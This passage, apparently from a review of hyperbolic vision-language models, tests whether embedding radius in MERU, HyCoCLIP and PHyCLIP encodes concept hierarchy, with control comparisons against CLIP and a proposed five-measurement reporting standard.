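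In another preregistered test, which did include CLIP, Kim and colleagues followed paths from a short phrase to the full caption it came from. For each of 935 pairs, they retrieved the nearest of 5,000 COCO captions at ten points along the path, then measured how steadily the retrieved captions moved from resembling the phrase to resembling the full caption. The average rank correlation was 0.78 for CLIP and between 0.63 and 0.72 for the hyperbolic models. Gradual change along a path is therefore a general effect of moving between two embeddings.

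Replacing the correct caption with one from another pair lowered the correlation by about 0.17 in CLIP and 0.22 to 0.29 in the hyperbolic models. So the hyperbolic paths were somewhat more sensitive to the correct caption, but this does not show that they follow a hierarchy. On paths that changed only the radius, none of the hyperbolic models clearly did better than a control that retrieved captions by norm alone.

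### Radius as a measure of generality

A more direct test of radial order compares the norms of a category and its members. Kim and colleagues used CIFAR-100, which sorts 100 classes into 20 broader groups, such as "dolphin" under "aquatic mammals". A class and its group are in the right order if the class lies further from the origin. The shuffle control re-matches classes and groups at random.

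| Model | True pairs in order (%) | Re-matched pairs in order (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MERU, small | 63 | 62.1 |
| MERU, base | 61 | 61.0 |
| MERU, large | 62 | 62.3 |
| HyCoCLIP, small | 56 | 55.9 |
| HyCoCLIP, base | 35 | 37.1 |
| PHyCLIP, base | 42 | 44.2 |
| PHyCLIP, large | 18 | 22.9 |
| MERU, base, retrained on GRIT (three runs) | 82, 84, 85 | 78.1, 77.1, 83.1 |

The 85% success rate in the last row is weak evidence of a hierarchy, because random pairs from the same model, used as a control, reached 83.1%. Most of the order comes from a general difference between the norms of class names and group names. Only one of the three runs exceeded its control by enough to meet the detection threshold, and no released hyperbolic model did.

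In a simulation, the test had an 80% chance of detecting an order that exceeded the control by 13.5 percentage points. PHyCLIP had the largest difference among the released models, about 5 points, but in the wrong direction. The test could easily miss a real effect as small as 5 points.

The shuffle control also hides one kind of useful order. If every class lay further out than every group, radius would perfectly separate the two levels, but true and re-matched pairs would both score 100%, so the difference would be zero. The released models do not have this order on this test, since at most 63% of their true pairs are in order. The retrained MERU models come closer, but the wording and length of the names could explain part of their result.

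Another analysis corrected for length and compared classes with groups within each branch. It found a small effect in the released base-size MERU, where the class had the larger corrected norm 61% of the time, but no such effect in HyCoCLIP or PHyCLIP. An interpreter could do better with direction, since a classifier that used only angles ranked a class as more specific than a group 80% to 84% of the time on branches it had not seen in training. Adding the norm brought no detectable gain, but the test had at most a 28% chance of detecting even a very large one, so whether MERU's radius adds anything to its angular structure remains unresolved.

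### Phrases, captions and unnormalised CLIP

The evidence for radial order is stronger when the general item is a phrase and the specific item is the full caption containing it. The caption lies further out than the phrase for 83% of pairs in the released base-size MERU, 98% in HyCoCLIP and 99% in PHyCLIP. In all three models, true pairs were in order more often than re-matched ones. When Kim and colleagues compared captions of matching length, the effect remained clear for HyCoCLIP and PHyCLIP but became much weaker for MERU.

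HyCoCLIP and PHyCLIP trained on exactly this relation, so their result shows that the training worked, not that they would place "dog" above "labrador". The norm also adds little information about which phrase belongs to which caption. In the released models, adding the difference in norm to a linear model that already included the cosine between phrase and caption explained at most 0.025% more of the variance.

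Kim and colleagues tested the lengths of CLIP's vectors before normalisation in three sizes of the model. On CIFAR-100, between 44% and 51% of the pairs were in order. The base-size model exceeded its shuffle control by enough to meet the threshold that every released hyperbolic model had missed. CLIP's training does not use these lengths, so a single positive result on this test is weak evidence of a learned hierarchy.

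Unnormalised CLIP strongly reversed the order for phrases and captions, giving full captions shorter vectors than their phrases. Longer texts therefore do not automatically get longer vectors, and the positive result in the hyperbolic models probably comes from something about their training. Testing a Euclidean model with variable vector lengths and the same entailment loss would show whether the cause is the loss or the geometry.

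### Taxonomy and angular structure

*Intriguing Properties of Hyperbolic Embeddings in Vision-Language Models* (Ibrahimi, Ghadimi Atigh and colleagues, 2024) compared released hyperbolic models with CLIP. The hyperbolic models did better at spatial awareness, resolving ambiguity and recognising unfamiliar inputs. Their distances also matched a taxonomy more closely, which is the result most relevant to hierarchy.

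Kim and colleagues reproduced this last result on CIFAR-100. For every pair of classes, they compared the number of steps between them in WordNet with the cosine distance between their text embeddings. The correlation was 0.370 for the base-size CLIP and 0.489 for MERU. They then tested whether radius contributed, by fitting

$$d_{\text{tree}} = \beta_0 + \beta_1\, d_{\cos} + \beta_2\, |\rho_i - \rho_j|$$

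and comparing it with a version that had no norm term. The table shows the share of variance that each version explains.

| Model, base size | Correlation | Explained by angle | Added by norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.370 | 13.7% | Not applicable |
| MERU | 0.489 | 23.9% | 0.13% |
| HyCoCLIP | 0.465 | 21.7% | 0.10% |
| PHyCLIP | 0.456 | 20.8% | 0.02% |

MERU's advantage is therefore real, but it lies in the directions of its embeddings, where an interpreter can find it with ordinary cosine similarity. The null result for norms is also fairly informative, because the test had 80% power to detect an added contribution of 0.9% in these three models. However, it does not test whether radius measures depth, because all 100 classes are meant to be at the same level, and a model that encoded depth perfectly might give them all similar norms.

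The size of the advantage depends on how the classes are matched to WordNet. Automatic matching gave 0.428 for MERU and 0.358 for CLIP, a much smaller gap. It included wrong meanings for 13 classes, such as sealing wax for "seal", which were corrected by hand in the main analysis.

Curvature does not obviously explain why MERU's angles match WordNet better. In retrained HyCoCLIP models, reducing the minimum allowed curvature, which also reduced c, raised the average correlation from 0.462 to 0.508. MERU also differs from CLIP in other ways, so the flat counterparts that Byrman and colleagues trained would be a better comparison.

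### Retrieving broad concepts

An interpreter may also want to find all the images that belong to a broad concept. To test this, Kim and colleagues averaged the embeddings of all the ImageNet classes below a WordNet concept and used this average to search for images. The table gives average precision, which is 1 if every relevant image ranks above every irrelevant one. "Broad" concepts are at depths 1, 3 and 5 in WordNet, and "narrow" ones are at depths 11 and 13.

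| Model | Broad, small encoder | Broad, base | Broad, large | Narrow, base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.160 | 0.194 | 0.194 | 0.567 |
| MERU | 0.180 | 0.179 | 0.203 | 0.579 |
| HyCoCLIP | 0.314 | 0.333 | Not released | 0.602 |
| PHyCLIP | Not released | 0.338 | 0.346 | 0.603 |

On broad concepts, the models trained with box supervision gain about 0.14 to 0.15, while MERU, which is hyperbolic but trained without boxes, stays within 0.02 of CLIP at every size. Hyperbolic embeddings alone therefore don't explain the gain.

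Box supervision may not be the only cause, because the released MERU models were trained on RedCaps and HyCoCLIP on GRIT. Testing the MERU models that Kim and colleagues retrained on GRIT would remove that difference, and testing a flat model with HyCoCLIP's losses would isolate the effect of geometry. The broad scores come from only 18 concepts, one of them at depth 1.

The test provides no information about radius. Averaging vectors that point in different directions produces a shorter vector, so queries for broad concepts lie nearer the origin in any model with variable lengths, even one that has learned no hierarchy.

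### PHyCLIP's factors as concept families

PHyCLIP is interpretable in a different way, because each of its 64 factors may represent a family of concepts. Yoshikawa and Matsubara examined factor 39, which represents mammals, and factor 9, which represents vehicles. The text "a photo of a dog" has its largest norm in factor 39 and lies near the origin in factor 9, while "a photo of a car" has the opposite pattern. The training images with the largest norms in factor 9 show vehicles and also items that people carry every day.

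The positions within factor 39 also resemble a small taxonomy. Dog-related words lie on one side and cat-related words on the other, with "chihuahua", "corgi" and "puppy" further out than "dog". In factor 9, the same words cluster near the origin. Nothing in the training specifies the order of these words.

Text that combines two concepts activates the factors for both. For example, "A dog and a car" has a large norm in factors 39 and 9. Taking the factor-by-factor maximum of the separate dog and car embeddings retrieves images similar to those retrieved with the combined text. Yoshikawa and Matsubara found the same pattern for "boy and bicycle" and "sunset and ocean".

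These readings are useful but come from selected examples. Factor 9 mixes two families, and two factors do not show how readable the other 62 are. The order of dog breeds doesn't extend to all categories. In the CIFAR-100 test, PHyCLIP's classes were no more likely to lie outside their own group than outside a random one.

The specialisation may not need curvature, because two possible explanations for it apply equally to flat factors. First, PHyCLIP's summed distance changes if a rotation mixes its factors, which gives each factor a distinct role. In CLIP, rotating all embeddings together leaves every similarity unchanged, so there is little reason for any particular eight coordinates to share a meaning. Second, summing distances pulls matching items together equally strongly in every factor, however close they already are, which encourages them to agree exactly in most factors and differ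 in a few.

Byrman and colleagues trained a flat version of PHyCLIP, and inspecting its factors would show whether the concept families still appear without curvature. Zaigrajew and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to find named directions in standard CLIP, and those directions offer another comparison.

### Separating unsafe content and removing concepts

*Hyperbolic Safety-Aware Vision-Language Models* (Poppi, Kasarla and colleagues, 2025) uses radius for content moderation. Its model, Hyperbolic Safety-Aware CLIP (HySAC), learns from safe images and captions paired with unsafe counterparts. Entailment losses place safe content nearer the root and unsafe content further out. A user can detect unsafe content by its position, or move an unsafe query towards the root to retrieve a safer alternative.

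This order differs from a visual-semantic hierarchy because a violent scene is not a more specific version of a peaceful one. Radius in HySAC partly measures safety because the training labels define it that way. This can be useful for moderation, but an interpreter cannot read radius simply as generality.

Safe-CLIP, HySAC's main flat competitor, trains unsafe inputs to resemble safe ones, whereas HySAC keeps the two apart. A difference in their results could therefore come from the training objective rather than the geometry. The closest control would be a flat model with variable-length embeddings, trained on the same pairs with flat versions of HySAC's losses. A linear probe on CLIP, trained with the same safety labels, would show how much of the detection requires a new embedding space.

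Pujol Vidal and colleagues compared concept removal in MERU and CLIP. They report that they removed the target concepts from MERU almost completely while keeping reasonable accuracy on others, especially when they removed several at once. They argue that removal reorganises MERU's hierarchy, whereas in CLIP it only disconnects images from their captions.

The unlearning method for CLIP is comparable to the one for MERU, but MERU's version also adjusts the entailment relations and regularises the norms. These steps have no direct equivalent for embeddings of fixed length. A flat model with variable-length embeddings could use both, so the comparison with CLIP does not show that curvature helps unlearning. The two models also differed before unlearning, as MERU already tended to label other animals as dogs.

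### The five-number report

Kim and colleagues propose that anyone who claims a hyperbolic hierarchy should report five measurements, separately for images and texts and for each factor in a model like PHyCLIP:

1. The distribution of the scaled radius u, including the shares above 0.84 and 1.
2. The distribution of cone widths and the share of saturated cones.
3. The violation rate in both directions, with the general item's cone tested for the specific item and the reverse.
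4. The share of pairs in radial order, minus the share after shuffling.
5. The variance that norm explains beyond angle, with a permutation test.

The table applies a short form of the report to three released base-size models, using their published measurements.

| Measurement | MERU | HyCoCLIP | PHyCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median u, images | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Saturated caption cones | 98% | 100% | 99% |
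| Photographs outside their caption's cone | 65% | 0.4% | 8.5% |
| Captions outside their photograph's cone | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Radial order beyond shuffling | 0.0 points | −2.1 points | −2.2 points |
| Variance added by norm | 0.13% | 0.10% | 0.02% |

The rows are easy to misread separately. For example, HyCoCLIP has a low violation rate, but its cones are fully open. The 100% in the reverse direction is consistent with a hierarchy, but a model that placed all texts nearer the origin than all images would also produce it.

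The report adds two checks for cases where more information is available. The first is the WordNet traversal test with thresholds fixed in advance. The second, which requires access to training, measures how each loss affects the curvature and can reveal a shortcut before training ends.

Passing all five would be strong but not conclusive evidence of an active hyperbolic hierarchy, and failing one does not rule out every kind of hierarchy. The fourth measurement misses a radial order that separates whole levels without distinguishing individual branches, so the raw share of ordered pairs should be reported with it. The first measurement matters less to an interpreter than the others, because a flat model with a reliable radial order would be just as readable. Including the same measurements for a flat counterpart would therefore make the report more useful.
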